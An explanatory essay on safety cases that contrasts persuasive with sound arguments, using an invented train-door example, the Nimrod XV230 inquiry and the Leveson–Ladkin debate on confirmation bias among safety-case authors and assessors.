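# Persuasiveness versus soundness in structured safety arguments

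## Safety cases, and how a convincing one can be wrong

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear power stations, oil platforms, railway signalling and military aircraft, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have begun to write them too. A safety case is one type of assurance case, which can also argue for other properties, such as security or reliability.

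A safety case's author usually works for the organisation that built or runs the system, and wants permission to use it. This makes sense because nobody else knows the system as well, but the reader cannot always tell whether the case is convincing because the system is safe or because the author argued well. British safety engineers have worried about this openly since at least 2009, when the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers.

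*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether to build, buy, license or deploy the system. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. The developer bears the burden of proof, so everyone is to treat the system as unsafe until the developer has shown that it is safe. Others may also read the case, including customers who will operate the system and members of the public whom it could harm, though *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) notes that most safety cases stay confidential.

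Safety cases originated largely in Britain, in response to accidents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The nuclear industry adopted them first. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 set up a licensing regime that required them. Piper Alpha killed 167 people, and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first recommendation was to require the operator of each offshore installation to submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations followed in 1992. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996, and the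 European railway signalling standard EN 50129 now prescribes the six parts a safety case must have.

In these industries, the division of labour between regulator and operator changed. Under the older, prescriptive approach, the regulator wrote detailed technical rules and the operator showed that it had followed them. Under the newer one, the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that it has met the goal by whatever means suit the system. This is attractive because rules tend to lag behind technology. Cullen also thought that the operator should be the first reader of its own case and should use it to satisfy itself that its activities were safe. The drawback is that the operator, which wants approval, now supplies the reasoning about safety, much of which used to be in the regulator's rules.

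### A train door

A small invented example shows the parts. A manufacturer has built a train with powered doors, which passengers open at stations by pressing a button. The doors must not open while the train is moving.

The top-level claim, which the whole case is meant to support, is that the doors do not open while the train is moving in passenger service. That claim means little without its context: which train, which line, what maintenance, what speed counts as moving, and how rare an unwanted opening must be for the regulator to tolerate it. The author then needs an argument step to break the top-level claim into sub-claims, which are smaller claims that someone can check. A common choice is to list the hazards and deal with each in turn. The author then gives evidence for each sub-claim.

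| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger presses the button between stations | The door controller ignores the button unless the speed sensor reads zero | 600 attempts on a test track at 5 to 120 km/h, all refused |
| The controller opens a door with no command | No single fault in the controller can start the door motor | A fault analysis, and tests with deliberately damaged controllers |
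| A latch gives way | The latch holds against the heaviest load it will meet in service | Load tests on twenty latches |

Real cases run to hundreds of claims, and engineers commonly draw them as diagrams, usually in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Argument, Evidence (CAE). GSN came out of the University of York in the early 1990s and is now defined by the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. In GSN each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, each argument step a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and each reference to evidence a "solution" in a circle. Ovals hold assumptions and justifications. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link a claim to its context. CAE, which the firm Adelard describes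 in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, has only three kinds of node, and the author may leave out the argument node where the step is obvious. In either notation the door case would be a short tree, with the top-level claim at the root and the test reports at the tips. A diagram makes it easier to see what is supposed to support what, but it does not make the support any better, and the working group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

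### Valid, sound and persuasive

Logicians call an argument valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) illustrates the difference with the syllogism that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and therefore Socrates is mortal. If Socrates is a cat, the argument is still valid, but it is unsound because the second premise is false.

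These definitions suit deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Hawkins points out that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that their premises only make the conclusion probable. Six hundred refused attempts to open a door are good evidence that the next attempt will be refused, but they do not prove it. To be useful to engineers, "sound" has to mean something a little weaker than it does in a logic textbook.

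One approach, *natural language deductivism*, counts a safety case as sound if all its deductive steps are valid and all its inductive steps pass a threshold of probability or credibility chosen in advance. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts this approach. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully because doubts accumulate. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps and each holds with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten hold is only about 0.6.

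In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept inductive steps while a case is still in development, but hold that every step should eventually be deductive. An author can always make a step deductive by writing down the missing premise. For example, "We have controlled these three hazards, so the door is safe" is inductive, but if the author adds "and there are no other hazards that matter", the conclusion follows strictly. This moves the uncertainty from the link between two claims, where a reader may overlook it, to a statement that somebody has to support with evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works with their method, accordingly calls an argument sound if it is valid and all its steps are so well justified that people can accept them as true.

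A safety argument is sound, on all these accounts, if its steps follow, good evidence supports its premises, and no serious doubt about it remains unanswered. Engineers call a stated doubt of this kind a defeater. A system can still have an accident even if its safety case is sound, or run for decades without one even if the case is worthless.

A persuasive argument is one that its readers accept, whether or not it is sound. Persuasiveness depends on the readers as well as the text, so a project manager might accept a safety case that alarms a brake engineer.

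The brake engineer would ask what happens to the door when the wheels slide. The speed sensor counts the turns of an axle. In autumn, when wet leaves cover the rails, a braking train can lock its wheels and slide. The axle stops turning and the sensor reads zero while the train is still doing 40 km/h. If a passenger who sees the platform coming presses the button at that moment, the controller opens the door, as its designers intended.

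Everything in the table is true. The controller does ignore the button unless the sensor reads zero, and it did refuse all 600 attempts, on a dry track. The fault lies in the step from the three sub-claims to the top-level claim, which works only if the list of hazards is complete. If the author omits that premise, the argument has a gap, and stating it makes the argument valid but unsound, because the premise is untrue. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses "All credible hazards have been identified" as its sample assumption when explaining the GSN assumption symbol, and defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. A reader who sees that assumption in an oval at the side of the diagram may well take it for a formality, even though the whole argument here depends on it.

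Suppose a rival manufacturer has a worse writer. Its safety case for the doors is ninety pages of prose with no diagram. It repeats material, including the latch tests, and doesn't reach its top-level claim until about page 60. But the writer drew up the hazard list with drivers and maintenance staff, checked it against ten years of incident reports from similar trains, and found the sliding problem there. The designers added a second speed measurement, by radar, and the doors now stay locked unless both readings are zero. The test team tried this on greased rails. Two early trials failed, and the case explains why and what the designers changed. It also states that it does not cover a train under tow with its power off, and that the operator must lock the doors by hand before towing. This argument is sound, or nearly so, though a busy official would probably rather read the first one.

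### What "compelling" asks for

Under the most widely quoted definition, a safety case must be both persuasive and sound. Its argument and evidence must together make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the procedure that the British Ministry of Defence issues to its equipment projects, repeats this definition from the ministry's safety standard. Rushby, in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, quotes the three adjectives and asks whether they are all the same. They differ because "valid" describes the argument itself, while "comprehensible" and "compelling" describe its effect on a reader.

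A charitable reader can take "compelling" to mean that the argument ought to convince a competent judge, which comes close to "sound". But the official who signs cannot observe soundness directly and has to go by whether the case seems convincing, and many things other than good evidence can make it seem so. The Military Aviation Authority passes on several warnings from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York. He says that complex, coloured diagrams dazzle people and make both author and reader overconfident. He also warns that it is too easy to draw a box that reads "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", point it at the hazard log, and so make an argument look straightforward when it is not.

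The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group goes further and suspects that such definitions help to cause bias, because they present the author's job as showing that the system is safe. It proposes that authors argue without bias for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of the system. It also insists that a case succeeds if it shows that the top-level claim does not yet hold, since the people in charge very much need to know this. This seems right, although a manufacturer with a delivery date to meet may find it hard to see such a case as a success.

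### Three routes to an unsound case

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and trust evidence for what one already believes or wants to show. It is the usual explanation for one-sided safety cases, but not the only one. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that cognitive biases are unintentional, so deliberately overlooking contrary evidence is not confirmation bias.

Suppose a driver reports to the first manufacturer that, on a wet November morning, the door buttons lit up while the train was still sliding into the station. An engineer who has worked on the door for two years and sincerely believes in it might, through confirmation bias, blame faulty lamps and file the report with the electrical complaints. Another engineer might understand the report but have a conflict of incentives, and leave it out of the safety case because the design is frozen and the company pays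 a penalty for each week of delay. A third might never see the report through lack of effort, having had one afternoon to write the case and copied the hazard list from the previous model of train.

All three could produce identical documents, so a reader who finds a hazard missing from a safety case learns that the case is unsound but very little about why.

In practice, the causes also reinforce one another. Hawkins lists three recurrent faults in safety cases: confirmation bias, starting assurance only after development has finished, and treating the case as a paperwork exercise. He notes that starting late adds to the pressure to show that the system is safe, which makes bias more likely, and that cases written as paperwork also tend to be late and biased. Kelly calls one common result the "apologetic safety case", in which the author discovers a problem after redesign has become too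 expensive and makes the best argument the available evidence will support.

Keeping the causes apart is still useful, because what helps with one may do nothing for another. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises authors to ask their colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", and the engineer who blamed the lamps might well have benefited from asking this. The engineer who copied the list needed more time and a conversation with some drivers. The engineer who left the report out already knew what was wrong with the safety case, so asking colleagues would not have led to the report being included.

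## What accident inquiries found in failed safety cases

Staff on an accident inquiry can collect a safety case's drafts and the minutes of meetings about it, and interview the people who wrote, reviewed and signed it. The best-known example is *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation. The Secretary of State for Defence appointed him in December 2007, after the loss of a military aircraft, to examine that aircraft's safety case, establish who was responsible for any failures, and assess more broadly how people compile safety cases.

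### The fire on XV230

Nimrod XV230 was a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it took on fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan and turned towards its area of operations. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that, eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor. Within a minute the fire had broken through the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar, declared an emergency and began to descend. They made their last radio contact five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot flying above reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

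The fire started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near where the wing meets the fuselage. SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, explains that the cross-feed duct, a pipe running through the bottom of this bay, carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. Haddon-Cave (2017) gives the temperature of the pipes as 400 degrees in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. Fuel pipes ran close by, and fuel probably reached the hot pipe through a gap between two types of insulation, according to a Ministry of Defence release carried by WiredGov (2007). The bay had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not get into it.

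This arrangement came about in stages. The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling unit that ran on the same hot air in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Both companies were forerunners of BAE Systems, which later wrote most of the safety case and so had to look for flaws in its predecessors' designs.

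Investigators could not examine most of the wreckage, because the aircraft had come down in hostile territory. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel. He was less sure where the fuel came from, and thought an overflow during refuelling more likely than a leaking coupling.

### Who wrote the safety case and who signed it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, but work on the Nimrod's had already begun. The London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the Review's figures, which show that the safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. A figure of more than £3 million also circulates, but Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* gives this as the consultancy fees for Nimrod Safety Case 2, a later document.

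BAE Systems wrote the first two phases. The third was the responsibility of the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence office that managed support for the fleet and had commissioned the work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems finished its two phases of work with 40 per cent of the hazards still "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. For many of the unfinished hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. When it handed the work over in 2004, it did not tell the project team or QinetiQ how many hazards were unfinished. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately withheld this number and gave the misleading impression that the task was complete and ready for signature.

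A careful reading of the reports should have exposed the gap, but the project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ, nominally the independent adviser, did not read them at all. The representative QinetiQ sent to the critical handover meeting was poorly briefed and asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work "without even having read any of the BAE Systems Reports", according to the Review's executive summary. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and the project team had never properly appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case, which therefore received almost no independent scrutiny.

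The project team then had to deal with the hazards that BAE Systems had left. Engineers usually grade a hazard by combining its severity with its likelihood, so even a catastrophic hazard can pass if they judge it improbable enough. Group Captain George Baber, who led the project team, told the coroner's inquest that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable". According to Army Technology, he said it deserved a higher grade, which would have triggered further action. The team passed H73 as "Tolerable". The RAF's Board of Inquiry, which investigated before Haddon-Cave, had also criticised this grading, calling it "overly optimistic", according to FlightGlobal.

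The invented train door case failed because its list of hazards was incomplete, whereas the Nimrod list did contain the fatal hazard as a numbered, named entry. Nobody assessed that hazard properly, and when the time came to close it, the project team gave it a grade that made it look settled. A reader who checked only whether the list was complete would have missed the problem.

The safety case's argument also probably persuaded nobody, since the signatories had read so little of it. The confident handover and the existence of a large document seem to have reassured them instead. To an outsider, QinetiQ's signature would have looked like a second opinion.

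### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought that a "general malaise" had undermined the Nimrod safety case. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who already believe this have little to learn from a safety case, so they only have to produce the document. Haddon-Cave called the result an archaeological exercise. The people preparing it dug out old design data and compliance records to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps in its safety. People working this way treat an open hazard as paperwork to complete.

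Thirty years of flying without a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If fires of this kind struck the fleet at a constant average rate of one every thirty years, the chance of having none in thirty years would be e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. At one fire every ten years, the chance would still be about 5 per cent. A clean record of that length can rule out frequent fires, but not a rate at which a fire is likely within a few decades.

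The rate was almost certainly not constant either. The refuelling equipment, which Haddon-Cave considered the most likely source of the fuel, was only about twelve years old when work on the safety case began. The airframes were ageing, and the RAF flew them more intensively from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Human Factors 101 reports a related observation from the Review that an analyst who looked only at past incidents could have called both Piper Alpha and the space shuttle Challenger safe on the day before each disaster.

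There had also been warnings. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. In November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but nobody worked out what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. The maintainers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, might have made the connection, but they had no part in drawing up the safety case and very few knew it existed.

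Complacency was only part of the explanation. Chapter 13 of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, describes the other pressures on the project team. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the ministry's in-service equipment, had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent between 2000 and 2005/06. Baber also had to support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and to keep old aircraft flying because their replacement was late. He told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of supervision above him. A former senior RAF officer recalled that an ambitious officer once had to focus on airworthiness, but by 2004 had to focus on his budget. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague, but did not think the pressures excused those failures.

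The Nimrod case combined confirmation bias, conflicting incentives and lack of effort, to different degrees in different organisations. The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway appears to have been sincere. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately kept silent about the open hazards, so teaching its managers about cognitive bias would not have helped much. QinetiQ needed to have someone read the reports.

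### The wider criticisms and the proposed remedies

Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases generally. Aerossurance reports that he found problems in "a significant proportion" of them, and his 2017 speech restates the twelve shortcomings he listed. Many safety cases were too long and written in language too obscure for the people who needed them. Some of the length served to justify invoices or to give the report what he called a "thud factor". Writers gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, they reconstructed design documents from decades before and described the machine as designed, ignoring its wear and age.

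Several criticisms concerned who wrote the safety cases. Project teams routinely hired consultants who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft and might never have seen one. The consultants themselves called their output "bumpf". Operators and maintainers contributed too little, and the cost was out of proportion to the risks. Many cases followed a repetitive format to satisfy the regulations, and in some firms secretaries had prepared them. Auditors checked how a case was produced but not its substance, and completed cases went unused.

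The item on Haddon-Cave's list most relevant to persuasiveness is the "self-fulfilling" safety case, whose author sets out to argue that the aircraft is safe and never asks what might make it unsafe. He saw the same risk in GSN. An author who begins a diagram with the goal "the system is safe" has fixed the conclusion before doing the analysis, and has to take care that the answer follows from the logic. Like Tim Kelly, Haddon-Cave distrusted elaborate diagrams, and he had seen GSN charts yards long.

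He proposed that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The regulator or the armed services would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line maintainers and operators. Each would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He proposed replacing the "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" of the ministry's standard with a plainer definition, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). He agreed with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. Kelly also stressed that a project needs someone to challenge the assumptions in a case as well as someone to develop it,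 and that the skills for challenging them are too often missing.

These remedies address the faults that Haddon-Cave described, but it is less clear that they would have saved XV230. In his speech he called the Nimrod Safety Case "entirely outsourced", but according to the Review's executive summary, the ministry's own project team carried out the third phase. H73 became "Tolerable" during that phase. Involving staff from Kinloss, who knew the state of the aircraft, would probably have helped more than writing the safety case in-house. The new definition also still requires "confirmation". An author who looks for confirmation that the risks are under control may be no more inclined to search for trouble than one who looks for a compelling case.

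The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement of December 2009. It set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, and outside auditors examined the authority's progress in 2012 and again for the *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014*. Despite the proposed new name, the authority's manual still calls the document an Air System Safety Case. Outside defence, ONR's *Safety cases*, the British nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, has an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates oil, gas and chemical sites, also worked the lessons into its guidance.

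### Lord Cullen's two inquiries

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into the October 1999 railway collision at Ladbroke Grove, in west London, which killed 31 people. The two inquiries are evidence for different things, although people often cite them together.

The operator of Piper Alpha did not have to submit a safety case before the disaster, and Cullen had no offshore safety cases to examine in his first inquiry. He argued for introducing them, but the inquiry provides no evidence of how well they work offshore.

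Railway companies were already writing safety cases by the time of Ladbroke Grove, so Cullen could hear from people who had used them. Haddon-Cave quotes their evidence at length. Mr Brown, an assistant chief inspector of railways, said from personal experience that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Major Holden, a former inspector, complained that auditors chased paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The consultancy Entec advised Cullen that employees who helped to produce a safety case would feel that they owned it. Several executives admitted that they were surprised by how valuable employees' contributions had been.

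Cullen himself saw a tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic. He thought a case need not set out every risk assessment in full, as long as it listed the methods the operator had used and where to find the details. Human Factors 101 attributes to him the remark that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The evidence Haddon-Cave quotes is mostly opinion, though from well-placed people. It concerns railway safety cases in general, and none of it traces the collision to a fault in a particular one.

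General warnings do not seem to have prevented the failures in the Nimrod Safety Case. Cullen's Ladbroke Grove reports came out in 2001, the year BAE Systems started work on the Nimrod, so warnings about hired authors, compliance-driven documents and shallow audits were in print before anyone had finished the safety case. The ministry had also received its own warning in July 1998, when an airworthiness review team reported low manning, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands in the Nimrod force. Officials dismissed the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

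### How much an inquiry can prove

Inquiries are very good at establishing how a safety case was produced and approved. Someone who studied only the finished Nimrod Safety Case could have found the open hazards and perhaps criticised the grade for hazard H73, but could not have discovered that the adviser had signed without reading. Haddon-Cave discovered this because he had witnesses, meeting records and nearly two years. He also named and criticised ten people, so he had good reason to be careful about who did what.

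His causal claims are harder to check. He concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible, because the hazard was already on the list and a hot pipe near fuel lines is a fairly obvious danger. But he knew which hazard had killed the crew. In 2004 H73 was one entry among many, and given thirty years without such a fire, a conscientious analyst might also have graded it too low. The Board of Inquiry agreed that the grading was too optimistic, but this is weaker support than it seems, since its members also knew the outcome.

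Accident inquiries follow failures, so investigators usually examine only the safety cases of systems that failed. Haddon-Cave did look beyond the Nimrod, but he wrote of "a significant proportion" rather than giving a count, and he did not compare the safety cases of aircraft that crashed with those of aircraft that did not. If 60 per cent of military safety cases were padded, outsourced and unread, finding these faults behind one accident would be unsurprising, and would be little evidence of how far they raise the risk of another. His list is more useful as a set of faults to look for than as a measure of what makes safety cases fail.

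Investigators also disagree about the same accident. The coroner reached a different view of where the fuel had come from, recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs, and accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected all three. He thought the coroner had misunderstood "as low as reasonably practicable", and he blamed structure, culture and procedure, not indifference.

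*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an anonymous web page, argues that Haddon-Cave's account of the causes starts too late. He traced the decline in airworthiness to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998 and the cuts that followed. The page traces it to an RAF supply policy that dates from 1987, took effect in January 1988 and ran through the 1990s despite regular internal warnings. It says that Haddon-Cave had this evidence and left it out. It also defends Baber, arguing that his predecessors should have left him a continuously maintained safety case and that he did more than they had by commissioning one.

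The critics' page quotes none of the audits it relies on, so its accusation that he suppressed evidence is hard to assess. But the critics have a point about the dates, and the Review itself offers some support for it. The airworthiness team that described a tired and undermanned Nimrod force reported in July 1998, before the cuts of the following years, so at least part of the decline must have started before those cuts. This affects whether it is fair to blame particular officers and which organisational reforms to choose. It does not affect the findings about who left H73 open, who graded it and who signed reports without reading them, which the critics' page does not contest. Some of the inquiry's staff were on secondment from the ministry, which might have fed suspicions about suppressed evidence, but according to the London Review of Books, the severity of the inquiry's conclusions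 left no doubt about its independence.

Engineers still disagree about whether the safety case made XV230 less safe or merely failed to make it safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that many objections to safety cases are anecdotal, but they take some seriously, including the argument by Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost. Sujan and colleagues also report the criticism that safety cases have sometimes encouraged a "tick-box" approach. Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security, but that safety cases were invaluable when used properly.

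The Nimrod evidence fits either view. The dangerous design was in place before anyone had to write a safety case for it, and the safety case process did put the duct on a list of hazards. But it also gave officials a signed document that let them stop worrying about the duct. There is no way to test whether a different instruction to BAE Systems between 2001 and 2005, such as to look for whatever might bring the aircraft down, would have changed the outcome.

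## Whether arguing for safety biases the people who do it

The best-known objection to safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson of MIT, who argues that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe become worse at noticing when it is unsafe. Psychologists' experiments that give two groups of people different instructions and compare the results bear on this objection.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) criticizes safety cases but uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. Many engineers use it more loosely, and this difference caused some of the dispute that followed.

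### Leveson's argument

Leveson's slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* give the most compact version of the argument. She starts from the premise that people can always argue that something is safe, and produce evidence for it, whether it is safe or not. She adds that people focus on evidence, and interpret it, in ways that confirm the goal they have set themselves. Someone writing a safety case aims to show that the system is safe, and will therefore concentrate on favourable evidence and build the argument from that. Leveson concludes that nobody should certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety, and that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

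The premise that people can always find an argument matters because a convincing safety case is informative only if unsafe systems seldom get one. Confirmation bias does harm by helping unsafe systems get convincing cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten new train door designs are safe and that every safe design gets a convincing case. If authors can also write convincing cases for eight in ten of the unsafe designs, about 8 per cent of the designs with convincing cases are unsafe. That is only slightly better than the 10 per cent a regulator would get by approving every design without reading the cases. If only one in ten of the unsafe designs gets a convincing case, about 1 per cent of the designs with convincing cases are unsafe.

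Arguing that a system is safe does not always bias the person making the argument. Tracy White, who has written several safety cases, gave a counterexample in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a post to the System Safety mailing list hosted by the University of Bielefeld. White had set out to show that an emergency door release made a passenger train safer, a natural expectation because an official inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device. The evidence showed that the release increased the risk and that removing or disabling it would make the train safer overall, so White could not make the intended claim.

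This shows that an honest author with clear evidence can give up the conclusion they started with. It is weaker evidence that authors usually do, because if bias had led White to miss contrary evidence on another project, White would remember that system as safe.

People who favour safety cases mostly accept that arguing for safety can bias the person doing it. *Assurance 2.0* calls confirmation bias "a natural concern" because those writing the case are building it to support the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, since the writer may be trying to demonstrate safety rather than assess it impartially. It also expects other biases, including overconfidence, groupthink and anchoring (staying too close to a first figure or impression). Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases as based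 on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever produce them at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible.

Leveson's evidence is less convincing than her reasoning. She states in her slides that the Nimrod investigation blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. This overstates what Haddon-Cave found, since he wanted the ministry to keep safety cases. She also reports that almost no evidence shows that safety cases work, and that most of the safety cases she has seen in the safety literature are incorrect, but she gives no count in the slides.

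Her best example of the alternative is a "non-advocate" risk assessment of an American missile defence system, in which analysts looked for ways the system could launch a missile inadvertently. They found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as its designers intended, as the invented train door did on wet leaves. There are at least three possible explanations for the result: the analysts were looking for danger, they were not advocates for the system, and they used STPA, Leveson's own technique for finding hazards in the interactions between components. The example therefore doesn't show how much the goal of finding danger contributed.

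### Whether a fixed procedure avoids the bias

If the people who write safety cases are biased, regulators might do better to prescribe what developers must do. Leveson defends this view in a mailing-list exchange headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). She writes that someone who has to follow a specific process is not subject to confirmation bias, because they do not choose what to tell the regulator and do not leave out negative evidence.

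She was answering Les Chambers, who had written the safety case for an environmental control system in an underground railway in Asia. Chambers agreed that confirmation bias is a natural human failing, but thought it just as common under every form of regulation, because the developer always supplies the evidence and can choose which facts to present. He added that how good the paperwork from a review or test looks often has nothing to do with how good the review or test was.

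Chambers seems to be right about most procedures, because they leave room for judgement. A rule can require a developer to test its software, but somebody still has to choose the tests. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, reports that testers tend to design and run more tests that confirm a program's expected behaviour than tests that could reveal failures. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing every test. That may be feasible for a familiar product such as a boiler, but it is much less feasible for a new kind of system, because nobody yet knows which tests matter.

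White also argues against relying on procedure alone. Piper Alpha had a deluge system, fire-resistant living quarters, lifeboats and emergency shut-off valves, all of which a prescriptive regulator might want to see. According to White, it lacked an explanation of how this equipment would work together to keep the platform safe.

Leveson also replied that Chambers's safety case was not the kind of document she was criticising. It recorded what the team had planned to do, what it did, and the evidence, and it referred to a hazard log for most of the detail. She called this merely a final report, which everyone writes. That is fair on her definition, but it means her criticism does not apply to many of the documents that engineers call safety cases.

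Even a safety case in her narrow sense may draw on work that had a different goal. Before writing one, engineers normally carry out hazard analyses, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) points out that the goal at this stage is to show that hazards exist, and argues that an author who builds the case directly on these analyses will be less biased. This would help if the author took the hazards seriously. The Nimrod hazard log included the fatal hazard, and the bias, or whatever else went wrong, came in after it was logged.

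### Ladkin's objection

Peter Ladkin, who has taught logic for decades at Bielefeld, doubts that safety cases have any special effect on the people who judge them. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) argues that assessors face much the same thing under any regime: documents full of arguments and evidence, and probably a couple of the people who wrote them. Some companies submit the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation certifiers and to assessors who work with safety cases, so any psychological effects should occur equally in both settings. Ladkin works closely with six to twelve professional assessors, and sees no difference in how they approach the two kinds of work and nothing he would call a systematic bias. He also has not seen confirmation bias systematically affect his students' ability to assess arguments once they have learnt what he teaches.

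The objection mainly concerns readers rather than the authors whom Leveson's premises mainly address. An assessor may judge a safety case fairly even though its author never looked at recent incident reports. In the *NYTimes* exchange, another participant, Andrew Rae, attributed to Leveson the further claim that the regulator slips into the author's way of thinking and stops acting as an adversary. Ladkin's observations bear more directly on that claim. Ladkin asked why, if it were true, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not "suffer from it in spades".

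Assessors who behave alike in both settings could be equally unbiased or equally biased, and a colleague watching them work would have trouble telling which. Ladkin's sample is also small, and he says he greatly respects the abilities of the people in it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "confirmation bias" means. In an earlier message, Ladkin uses the term only for cases where someone believes a thing, acts as if it were true, experiences the world accordingly, and ends up believing it more strongly for that reason alone. He thinks accepting a safety case because it is long and honest people worked hard on it is a different fault that deserves its own name. Regulators have reason to worry about this fault whether or not it counts as confirmation bias.

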